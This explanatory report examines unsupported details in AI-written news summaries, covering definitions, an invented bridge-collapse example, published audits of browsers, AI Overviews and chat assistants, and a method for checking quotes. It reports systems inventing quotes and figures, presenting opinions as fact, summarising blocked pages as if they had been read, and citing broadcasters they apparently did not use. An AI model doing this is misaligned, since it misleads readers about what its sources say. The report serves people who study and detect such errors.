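# Unsupported details in AI summaries of several news articles, with and without examples in the prompt

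## What counts as an unsupported detail

Multi-document news summarisation is the task of writing one short text from several news articles about the same event. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, now do much of this work. Some of their summaries contain a quote, figure or cause that appears in none of the articles. Researchers usually call such an addition a hallucination. This report calls it an *unsupported detail*, which means anything in a summary, true or false, that the source set neither states nor implies. The source set is the group of articles the model received for that summary.

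### The task and the prompt

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) define the task formally. A model receives N documents, d₁ to d_N, and K conditions, c₁ to c_K, such as a topic or a length limit, and must write a summary that meets every condition and that the documents support. Summarizing one article is mostly selecting and shortening. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) points out that a model summarizing several must also combine information from different places, avoid repeating what the articles share, and stay consistent over a much longer input.

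Most people now use an instruction-tuned model for this job. Developers make one by taking a plain text predictor and adjusting its parameters on many language tasks rewritten as requests, using either sample answers or a reward for good ones. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of the difference. Given a Daily Mail article about a £140,000 handbag, the untuned GPT-3 Davinci model wrote a summary followed by a stray question about the article's main idea. It also called the bag the most expensive in the world, which contradicts the article. The instruction-tuned version wrote a coherent summary with no such error.

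The text that a user sends to the model is the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the articles and an instruction. Zhang and colleagues used "Article: [article]. Summarize the article in three sentences. Summary:", and for several articles the skeleton becomes:

```
Article A: [text]
Article B: [text]
Article C: [text]
Summarise the articles in three sentences.
Summary:
```

A few-shot prompt puts finished examples in front of the real job:

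```
Article A: [text, example 1]
Article B: [text, example 1]
Summarise the articles in three sentences.
Summary: [finished summary, example 1]

[further examples in the same form]

Article A: [text]
Article B: [text]
Article C: [text]
Summarise the articles in three sentences.
Summary:
```

Researchers call it in-context learning when a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. The examples are often reference summaries, the human-written summaries that a dataset pairs with its articles, and their quality varies a good deal.

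### Supported and true are different tests

A summary is faithful when the source set supports everything in it, even if the wording differs. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, accept paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article. The rating guideline in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) specifically allows a summary to use broader terms, combine information from different parts of the text, and draw conclusions, as long as the original meaning supports them. Omissions don't count against faithfulness, so a faithful summary can leave out the main news.

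*Factual* means true in the world. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example of details that are factual but unsupported. A BBC article on asylum seekers referred to "Mr Juncker", and a summary by a model named BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article.

Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers in 2020 on whether adding background knowledge to a summary is a fault. They favored allowing it, since a good sports report also draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. Cao and colleagues agree that such additions can help a reader who has never heard of Juncker. But the additions make a summary harder to check, because a checker can tell from the articles alone whether they contain a detail but needs an outside source to decide whether it is true.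 *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also draws on this distinction. A model's background knowledge can also be out of date. Juncker left the Commission in 2019, so a model that added his title to a summary of a 2020 article would have been wrong.

The evidence on how often unsupported details prove true is old and comes from summaries of single BBC articles. Maynez and colleagues, working with 500 articles and models from 2020 and earlier, found that over 90% of unsupported details were wrong. Cao and colleagues checked names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries. Of the 862 that had no basis in the article, 441 (51%) were true. BART was a newer model, but part of the gap is probably due to the earlier annotators judging each summary as a whole, so that one wrong name was enough to fail it. Even in the BART summaries, only about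 half of the unsupported details were true, so the chance that such a detail is true is a poor reason to accept it.

### Contradicted and absent

An unsupported detail is *contradicted* if it conflicts with the sources and *absent* if the sources contain nothing about it. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (Afzal, Vladika and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with an article about an earthquake in 2020. A summary that dates the earthquake to 2015 contradicts the article, while one that mentions a flood adds a detail absent from it. Researchers call contradicted details intrinsic and absent ones extrinsic.

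Even a detail that contradicts the source can be true. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded. The model's answer is 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the source.

Researchers have changed how they use these terms. For Maynez and colleagues, *intrinsic* covered any misuse of the article's own material, including a statement that the article merely fails to confirm. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use it only for contradictions. The meaning of *extrinsic* has changed more. *The Map of Misbelief* and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) tie it to the model's training data, so it no longer concerns only what the articles contain. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no agreed definition of *hallucination*, and some researchers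 reserve the word for claims that a model makes with unwarranted certainty.

Belem and colleagues use "hallucination" very broadly. Two of their four error types are misrepresented details and fabrications, which are unsupported in the sense used here. The other two cover points that are too generic, repetitive or off the requested topic, which the articles may fully support. A published hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it includes.

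### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from five collections:

- **CNN/DailyMail** (one article per summary): *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) built it from about 312,000 news stories, joining the highlight bullets of each into a summary.
- **XSum** (one article): Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles and used the introductory sentence of each as its summary.
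- **Multi-News** (2 to 10 articles): Fabbri, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-News*, paired 56,216 source sets with summaries by the editors of newser.com.
- **DiverseSumm** (10 articles): Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, gathered 245 news stories, each with questions that its articles answer differently.
- **SummHay** (100 documents per topic): Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of a Haystack*, had language models write news articles and conversations around planted facts, which recur across the documents.

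The number of articles in a source set matters when interpreting results. In the training part of Multi-News, about four sets in five hold only two or three articles. The number also affects the length of few-shot prompts, because each example includes its own source set. Zhang and colleagues kept their five example articles under 150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) because the models could read so little at once. An average Multi-News source set runs to about 2,100 words and its summary to 264, so five such examples would add nearly 12,000 words before the articles to be summarised.

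### An invented example: the bridge at Lomar

The town of Lomar, its bridge and everyone in this example are invented. The source set has three articles.

- **Article A (Monday).** A bridge in Lomar collapses and 12 people are hurt. Mayor Ana Ruiz says: "We will find out why."
- **Article B (Tuesday).** The number of people hurt is 15. An inspection found rust in 2019.
- **Article C (Tuesday).** The ministry puts repairs at 4 million euros. An opposition councillor says that budget cuts delayed maintenance.

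A model returns this summary:

> A bridge in Lomar has collapsed, hurting 15 people. "This should never have happened," said mayor Ana Ruiz. An inspection found rust in 2019, and budget cuts delayed maintenance. Repairs will cost 4 million euros, 20% over the first estimate.

To check a summary for unsupported details, a person or a program splits it into claims, each a single checkable statement that makes sense on its own.

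| Claim | In the source set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge collapsed | Article A | Supported |
| 2. The collapse hurt 15 people | 15 in B, 12 in A | Supported by B, against A |
| 3. Ruiz said "This should never have happened" | A has a different quote | Unsupported: invented |
| 4. An inspection found rust in 2019 | Article B | Supported |
| 5. Budget cuts delayed maintenance | A councillor's accusation in C | Unsupported: accusation turned into fact |
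| 6. Repairs will cost 4 million euros | The ministry's figure in C | Supported |
| 7. That is 20% over the first estimate | No earlier estimate anywhere | Unsupported: invented |

Claims 3 and 7 do not appear in the source articles. Ruiz may well have said the words quoted in claim 3, but a quotation is supported only if one of the articles contains it. The 20% in claim 7 can't be calculated from the articles because they give only one cost figure. If the ministry's website listed a first estimate of 3.33 million euros, claim 7 would be true but still unsupported by the articles.

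Claim 5 is harder to classify. It reports one person's opinion as a general claim, an error that Belem and colleagues list among their misrepresented details. No article denies that budget cuts delayed maintenance, so the claim isn't contradicted. Article C mentions the cuts, but only as an accusation, and no article states the delay as a fact. "Absent" is therefore the better label, though the error would be intrinsic under the older definition of Maynez and colleagues. Writing "an opposition councillor blamed budget cuts" would fix the error, because the articles fully support that wording.

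Claim 6 also drops an attribution, since the 4 million is the ministry's estimate. It passes here because the ministry gave the figure itself and nobody in the articles disputes it, though a strict editor might fail the claim.

The support rate is the share of claims that the source set supports:

support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 7 ≈ 57%

That number depends on how the checker divides the text into claims. Counting "Ana Ruiz is the mayor" as a separate claim gives 5 of 8, or 62.5%, for the same summary. Changing the unit makes a bigger difference. Huang and colleagues judge faithfulness sentence by sentence, which gives 25% because only the first of the four sentences above is free of unsupported details. Maynez and colleagues count a whole summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support, so this one would count as hallucinated. Percentages from different studies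 can't be compared without checking which unit each study uses.

### Why several articles make the judgement harder

A summary of a single article can be compared with only one account. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models detect unsupported details. It assumes that the source article is true, so a faithful summary cannot be false. That assumption fails when two articles disagree about a fact, because at least one of them must be wrong and a summary can faithfully repeat its error.

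Claim 2 is a mild case of this problem, because the articles are a day apart, which suggests that 15 is an updated count. If both figures had appeared on Tuesday evening, a summary that gave only the 15 would have hidden a disagreement and still counted as supported. Huang and colleagues therefore score faithfulness separately from coverage, which measures how many of the differing answers the summary includes. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) report in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* that systems built on language models tend to smooth over disagreement and give too much room to the majority view. A summary can do this even with a high support rate. Some newer systems, such as the one in *Attributable by Construction* (2026), include a separate model to detect conflicts.

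Differing accounts are common enough to plan for. The stories in DiverseSumm have an average of 2.49 questions that the articles answer differently, with an average of 3.41 distinct groups of answers to each. Huang and colleagues kept only stories that had at least one such question left after filtering, but that was still 245 of the 400 they started with. Many of the differences are of viewpoint and involve no contradiction. Belem and colleagues note that SummHay contains no contradictory facts, so a good score on it doesn't show how a model handles a conflict.

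Whether a detail is supported can also depend on dates. Article A was right on Monday if only 12 injuries were known by then. Without publication dates, neither a person nor a program can tell an update from a contradiction. Words such as "yesterday" can also cause errors. If article B says the bridge collapsed "yesterday" and a summary written on Wednesday copies the word, the summary gives the wrong day even though its wording matches the source.

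A claim can also draw on more than one article. "The collapse hurt 15 people and will cost 4 million euros to repair" is fully supported, but only by B and C together, so a checker who reads the articles one at a time will not find the whole claim in either. Belem and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared each point in a summary with a list of single facts. In most of the points that their method wrongly marked as hallucinated, the model had merged two ideas.

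The opposite mistake, accepting an unsupported detail as supported, is easier to miss. Suppose the summary had read, "Rust found in 2019 went untreated because of budget cuts." The rust is in article B and the cuts are in article C, as an accusation, so a quick check of the key words finds both. But no article connects the two or covers whether the rust was treated.

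## How often models add unsupported details when given no examples

Published rates for unsupported details range from about 1% to 75%. Much of that variation depends on whether researchers counted bullet points, sentences, single claims or whole answers. None of the researchers' requests included examples, but several of the systems they tested are commercial products whose hidden built-in prompts may contain some.

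### Summaries of 2 to 10 documents

In the summer of 2024, Belem and colleagues tested five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.1 (70B) from Meta and Qwen 2 (72B) from Alibaba. Using documents from SummHay, they built 500 sets of news articles and 500 sets of conversations at each of five sizes (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents). The news articles covered topics such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The prompt named a subtopic and asked for a concise bulleted list of everything in the documents about it, with one sentence per point.

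Belem and colleagues took SummHay's planted facts about the requested subtopic as reference points. Their hallucination rate is the share of a summary's points that match no reference point, averaged over all summaries:

hallucination rate = average over summaries of (unmatched points ÷ all points in the summary)

Short and long summaries have equal weight in this average. If one summary has 2 unmatched points out of 4 and another has 1 out of 10, the rate is 30%, the average of 50% and 10%, even though only 3 of the 14 points (21%) are unmatched.

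GPT-4o-mini did the matching as a judge model, meaning a language model that grades text. It labelled each match as full, partial or absent. The researchers counted partial matches as correct, which changed the results by less than 5 percentage points for news but by about 30 for conversations.

The average hallucination rate was between 20% and 45% in news, depending on the model and the number of documents, and between 52% and 75% in conversations. The abstract gives only the highest figure, "up to 75%", which is misleading for anyone interested in news because it comes from conversations such as doctor's appointments and sales calls. That figure can also count details that the sources support, because the reference points cover only the requested subtopic. For example, if someone asks for a summary of repair costs in the Lomar articles and the summary also mentions the rust found in 2019,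 that detail counts as hallucinated, although article B fully supports it.

To find out what the errors were, the researchers read more than 700 points by hand, all from summaries of two documents. This is how the errors in the news summaries broke down:

| Model | Errors | Generic or uninformative | Against the instructions | Misrepresented detail | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
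| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

The rows add up to more than 100% because one point can have several faults. Most of the errors were generic, repetitive or off-topic points. Of the 218 errors in the table, about 7 were fabrications and about 49 misrepresented a detail, so at most about a quarter were unsupported details. If that share also held for larger sets, counting only unsupported details would reduce the 20% to 45% in news to roughly 5% to 12%. This is a rough estimate, partly because fabrications are easy to miss. Belem and colleagues note that they often consist of a slight change in wording.

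#### More documents

Going from 2 to 10 articles increased the average length of the news input from about 1,770 tokens to 8,640. For most models the hallucination rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points, but for Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose by up to 10. Adding articles affected completeness more, with summaries covering a smaller share of the reference points as the sets grew.

The rate could have stayed steady even if the models handled ten articles less well than two. With small sets, most models listed more points than there were reference points to match. Sets of two news articles averaged 5.2 reference points on the subtopic and sets of ten averaged 9.2, so a long list was more likely to be right with the larger set. Ten articles of about 750 words each are also not much text for current models, and the results don't show what happens with fifty.

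#### Only what the articles share

Belem and colleagues asked models to include only information that appeared in at least two of the source documents. The summaries became shorter, but the hallucination rate rose by an average of 10.47 percentage points for news and 4.20 for conversations.

The models don't seem to have invented more. In the hand-checked news summaries, fabrications accounted for at most 2.4% of any model's errors under this instruction. Most errors, roughly 59% to 67%, were points found in only one of the two articles. Such a point can be faithful to the sources, but an editor who assumes both articles confirm it will trust it too much.

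#### Where the errors appear

For all five models, points near the end of the list were less accurate than points near the beginning, whether the models summarized 2 documents or 10. The first three points didn't follow this trend, because models often opened with a broad statement that matched no reference point. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" points. Some of the decline is therefore due to empty conclusions, which do less harm than a wrong figure.

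The researchers also checked which documents the erroneous points came from. They treated a point as copied from a document if the two shared any run of 50 characters. For three of the five models, slightly more of the copied errors came from the last documents in the prompt. This method can't trace invented points, since they have no matching passage.

#### A subtopic that no document covers

In another test, Belem and colleagues took 250 examples and replaced the subtopic in each with one that fit the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. For the Lomar articles, a request about the rescue operation would be similar. The prompt included an instruction to write "No insights found" if the documents contained nothing relevant.

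Llama 3.1 did best, declining to write a summary in 71% of the news cases. GPT-4o wrote one anyway in up to 44% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 79% of the conversation cases. The models generally got worse as the number of documents grew, although Llama 3.1 dropped by less than 8 percentage points. These figures count every summary written when the model should have declined, even if it reported real facts about another subtopic. They still suggest that a request with a false premise is riskier than an ordinary one, at least with models from 2024.

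### Answers from a file of 300 documents

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, used real documents and counted whole answers. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025 they tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages from uploaded documents and cites them.

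The researchers gave each product five requests, ranging from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. Only one of the five explicitly asked for a summary. They made each request with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so it produced 10 answers and the others 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

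Twelve answers (30%) had at least one error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The paper reports 4 faulty answers out of 10 for Gemini and 6 out of 15 for ChatGPT, but the labels are probably swapped, since only ChatGPT had 10 answers. Swapping them back doesn't change the percentages.

With so few answers, the percentages are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 38% for 2 faulty answers out of 15, and about 17% to 69% for 4 out of 10. Hagar and colleagues present the results as a guide to the kinds of error, not as precise rates. They attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations. That is plausible, but the products also differ in their models and in how they process documents, so the cause is uncertain.

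The tie between ChatGPT and Gemini also depends on counting faulty answers rather than individual errors. Gemini's faulty answers had 4 errors on average and ChatGPT's had 1.5, so ChatGPT would have been well ahead if errors had been counted.

Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents didn't support. For instance, the products described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that. They also stated a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. In one of the more serious cases, ChatGPT presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Invented names and numbers were rare, though several errors involved made-up quotations.

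### Browser summaries of single articles

The largest test on news covers summaries of single articles. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) examined the summary functions built into Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity Comet. In February and March 2026, they had each browser summarize the same 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

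A judge model, GPT-5.5, rewrote each summary as a list of sentences that make sense on their own. It then compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The last two labels correspond closely to contradicted and absent details. A sentence passed only if the article supported every fact in it.

| Browser | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
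|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but Comet produced far more summaries with no failed sentences. The better choice depends on whether the user can tolerate a few small errors. The subject of the article mattered much less than the browser, with average accuracy ranging from 80.7% for articles on guns to 85.7% for articles on courts. The outlet's political leaning made no significant difference.

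#### How reliable the judge was

Xia and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels on 880 sentences from 90 summaries. The labels matched on 94% of the sentences. The judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.91. In a separate check of the rewriting step, 204 of 206 sentences were accurate.

Two human annotators independently labelled a subset of 269 sentences and agreed on only 87% of them before settling their differences. One annotator then labelled the remaining sentences alone. Given this level of disagreement, a difference of two or three points between systems could reflect who did the labelling, but the gap of nearly 12 points between Edge and Chrome is too large to explain that way.

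#### What the errors were

An annotator found 163 sentences in the sample of 880 that the articles contradicted or didn't fully support. They fall into these groups:

- **Attribution errors (51).** The summary credits a statement or action to the wrong person or to too many people, often because it merges two speakers into one sentence.
- **Overinterpretation (37).** The summary states as fact something that the article only implies.
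- **Inaccurate wording (27).** One summary referred to "Russian-speaking minorities" where the article had "Russian minorities".
- **Accurate background (19).** A summary identified two stock indexes as Indian, which is true but wasn't in the article.
- **Material from elsewhere on the page (19).** One summary took the name of a city from the title of an embedded video.
- **Made-up claims (9).** One summary of an article about Donald Trump's trial in Manhattan added legal proceedings in Michigan that the article never mentioned.
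- **A corrected error (1).** The article gave the wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci, and the summary gave the right one.

The made-up claims amount to about 1% of the 880 sentences, but each was in a different summary, so 9 of the 90 summaries (10%) had one. The 10% figure is more relevant to an editor deciding whether to publish a summary unread.

Xia and colleagues conclude that browser summaries are "broadly accurate". They contrast this with earlier audits by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, in which AI assistants had to find their own sources to answer questions about the news. Their conclusion is reasonable if the main concern is invented details. It is less reassuring about attribution, which accounted for nearly a third of the errors and can matter a great deal in political news.

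The published rates also leave out failures in which a page showed a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors, but the browser returned a convincing summary anyway. Xia and colleagues removed these cases by searching screenshots for phrases such as "verification required". The filter removed 628 of 15,428 apparent summaries in Chrome, or about 4%, and 7 each in Edge and Comet. Some of the text may have come from a part of the page that the browser could still read, but a user who sees only the summary can't tell whether the browser had access to the article.

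### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are closer to multi-document summaries, because a version of Gemini writes them from several web pages and links to those pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about one in nine claims in the Overviews lacked support. Petrova (2026) reported the figure in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

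Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sports, and collected 7,583 overviews. The median overview cited 8 pages. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% had support, including 4.4% that the pages supported only in vaguer terms. The other 11.0% consisted of three groups:

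- 7.0% were absent from the cited pages.
- 2.7% contradicted a cited page.
- 1.4% concerned something on which the cited pages disagreed.

The study treats disagreement between articles more strictly than some other studies do. For example, the Lomar summary's claim that 15 people were hurt would count as unsupported because articles A and B give different figures. Without such cases, the rate for AI Overviews would be 9.6%.

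The true rate could be much lower. Xu and colleagues didn't collect posts and videos from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, so a claim taken from one of them could look unsupported. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather claims could also look unsupported because the overviews showed live temperatures and forecasts, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages hours or days later. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were judged to be supported, compared with 94.8% in health.

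Errors in splitting the text into facts could raise or lower the rate. In a check of 100 overviews, the judge model had left out 273 facts, about one in six, and the study doesn't report whether the pages supported them. Human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked, and the model was too lenient in the other two.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, reports much worse results for the same product. It covers 3,474 overviews with 24,060 statements. About half of the statements had a citation that an automatic checker called HallOumi could score, and the cited text supported only 47.1% of those statements.

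The difference from the 94.8% for health is too large to be due to chance, and the studies used different methods. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the overview cited. The medical study compared each statement only with its own citations, so a true statement with the wrong link would fail. The two studies also used different checkers and questions, and the health category in Xu and colleagues had only 74 overviews. The medical study's test is more relevant to a reader who follows the link beside a sentence, but checking all the sources is a better test of whether the system invented the sentence.

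### Newer models

The most recent measurements on news in this report date from February to April 2026, and developers have released stronger systems since then. Results from other kinds of text give some idea of the trend, but they cannot replace a test on news.

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models that explore data such as company filings and hospital records and report what they find. It counted findings that were true but that a model could not have derived from the data. These averaged 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and most models had none. The prompts restricted the models to patterns in the data, which may have kept these numbers low. The count also excludes false additions, so it covers only some unsupported details.

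The rates for summaries are higher. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports leaderboard results in which a judge model grades summaries with the help of human-labelled examples. The rates range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 15.85%. Larger models aren't always more faithful, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly worse than the smaller Flash version. Vectara, a company that runs another leaderboard, rebuilt its test with harder material to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changes like this help compare current models, but old and new scores can't be compared to measure progress.

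### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | Unit counted as an error | Sources | Systems | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, news | Summary point that matches no reference point | 2 to 10 articles | Five models from 2024 | 20% to 45% |
| Belem and colleagues, conversations | Same | 2 to 10 conversations | Same | 52% to 75% |
| Hagar and colleagues | Answer with at least one error | 10, 100 or 300 documents | ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, mid-2025 | 30% |
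| Xia and colleagues | Sentence with any contradicted or unverifiable fact | 1 article | Edge, Comet and Chrome, early 2026 | 17.2% |
| Xia and colleagues, hand check | Sentence with a made-up claim | 1 article | Same | About 1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim that is absent, contradicted or disputed | Median of 8 web pages | Google AI Overviews, spring 2026 | 11.0% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Statement without support in its own citation | Pages cited for that statement | Google AI Overviews, medical | 52.9% |

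The table's figures for AI Overviews (11%) and the products in the TikTok test (30%) can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of claims and the second is a share of answers. An average overview has about 13 claims, and 58% of overviews have at least one unsupported claim, which is about twice the error rate of the products in the TikTok test. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, 78% of overviews would have at least one, but the errors cluster in certain overviews. Even the comparison by whole answer isn't fair, since the questions, the documents and the rules for what counts as an error were all different.

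The number of sources doesn't explain the differences either. The browsers had only one article to summarize, yet their rate is higher than that of AI Overviews, which cite a median of eight pages. One reason is that the browsers were scored by sentence, a stricter unit because a single unsupported fact fails the whole sentence. Extra sources can also make a claim easier to support, because any of them may contain it. To measure the effect of adding articles, a study has to keep the models, unit and judge the same, as Belem and colleagues did.

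Comparisons within a study are much safer. The same judge scored Edge's and Chrome's summaries of the same articles, so the difference between them is probably real, at least for the versions available in early 2026. As a starting estimate for summaries of several articles, Xu and colleagues' range of 5% to 11% of claims is the closest match, because it comes from a recent system working with several sources. But those summaries answer search questions, and many of the sources aren't news articles, so the rate for a particular model and set of articles could easily fall outside that range.

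## Invented quotes, wrong figures and lost attribution

A hallucination rate counts a vague sentence and a made-up quotation equally. In news, the most harmful errors are invented quotes, wrong figures and dates, and opinions no longer attributed to the person who holds them. Simple rules can find many of the invented quotes and wrong numbers, but finding lost attribution usually takes a human reader.

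### The broadcasters' studies

The widest evidence on all three problems comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the four assistants the same 30 questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and told them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers. The study collected about 3,000 answers, including some to local questions, but the percentages below come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

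| Significant problem with | Share of answers | Lowest and highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | 45% | 26% and 67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% and 51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8% and 40% |
| Direct quotes (only answers that had any) | 12% | 2% and 25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% and 17% |

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the errors, defines a significant problem as one that could materially mislead the user. Results vary widely between broadcasters, partly because each rated only about 120 answers and partly because some journalists may have been stricter than others.

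The BBC published a smaller study in February 2025, based on 362 answers from December 2024. Journalists found significant problems in 51% of them. The BBC's share of the later study had 237 answers, and 37% of them had significant problems. The 14-point fall is too large to attribute to chance, but the two rounds used different versions of the products, and the BBC tested paid versions of at least three of them in the first round. Opinion presented as fact fell from 12% of answers to 3%, while accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

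The EBU (2025) wrote in its press release for the October study that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No further round seems to have followed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures. Those figures are for products that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old.

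The figures also combine errors in summarizing sources with errors from using outdated ones, because the assistants searched the web for their own sources. Asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It took this from a 2023 CBC story, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC page from 2006. Both answers were faithful to their sources but out of date. Someone who chooses the articles for the model avoids most errors of this kind, so the 20% for accuracy is probably too high for that use.

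The request to use a particular broadcaster may also have caused errors. In 54% of Gemini's answers, the evaluators noted a claim such as "according to RTVE" with no link, or with a link to another source. The EBU suspects that Gemini named the broadcaster to follow the request without actually using it as a source.

### Quotes

Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained a direct quote, and 12% of those had a significant problem with the quote. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which implies a combined rate of about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. Search errors matter less here than elsewhere in the study because the evaluators compared each quote with the source the assistant cited for it.

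The BBC's first round has a similar figure, 13%, which the BBC calculated by dividing 8 faulty quotes by the 62 answers that contained quotes. The BBC, and Nieman Lab after it, presented this as the share of quotes from BBC articles that were wrong or missing from the article. That share is probably lower, because an answer can contain several quotes. With so few answers, the margin of error is also wide, roughly 7% to 23%, and the two rounds can't show whether quoting got better or worse.

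#### Why editors miss them

A false quote usually sounds like something the person would say. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that The New York Times published one attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader. It was an AI-generated summary of his views, in words he had not used. The summary might have been acceptable if it had been presented as a paraphrase instead of a quote.

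Ordinary editing does not reliably catch these errors. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotes that failed a later check. When The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, an error also got past the safeguards (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

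#### A test for quotes

Quotes are the easiest of the three to check by program, because a direct quote should repeat the source word for word.

1. Extract every passage between quotation marks in the summary, along with the speaker that the summary names.
2. Make the punctuation uniform in the summary and the articles. Turn curly quotation marks and apostrophes into straight ones, reduce line breaks and double spaces to single spaces, and ignore capital letters and a final comma or full stop.
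3. Search every article for exactly those words. Accept a match only if the words are also inside quotation marks in the article.
4. If there is no exact match, find the closest passage and count how many words someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. A few changes suggest an altered quote and many suggest an invented one.
5. For each match, read the surrounding sentences in the article and compare the speaker with the one in the summary.

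Claim 3 in the Lomar summary fails at step 4. The only quote in the articles is "We will find out why", which shares no word with "This should never have happened", so the program reports an invented quote. The broadcasters' examples are harder:

| Quote in the answer | What the speaker or source had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" (Gemini) | Nothing like it in the cited source | No match: invented |
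| A statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne (Perplexity) | "funny" where the answer had "loving", and small changes elsewhere | 4 changes in 22 words: altered |
| A union leader on "drastic pay reductions" (Perplexity) | "savage pay cuts" | 9 changes in 14 words: altered or invented, depending on the cutoff |
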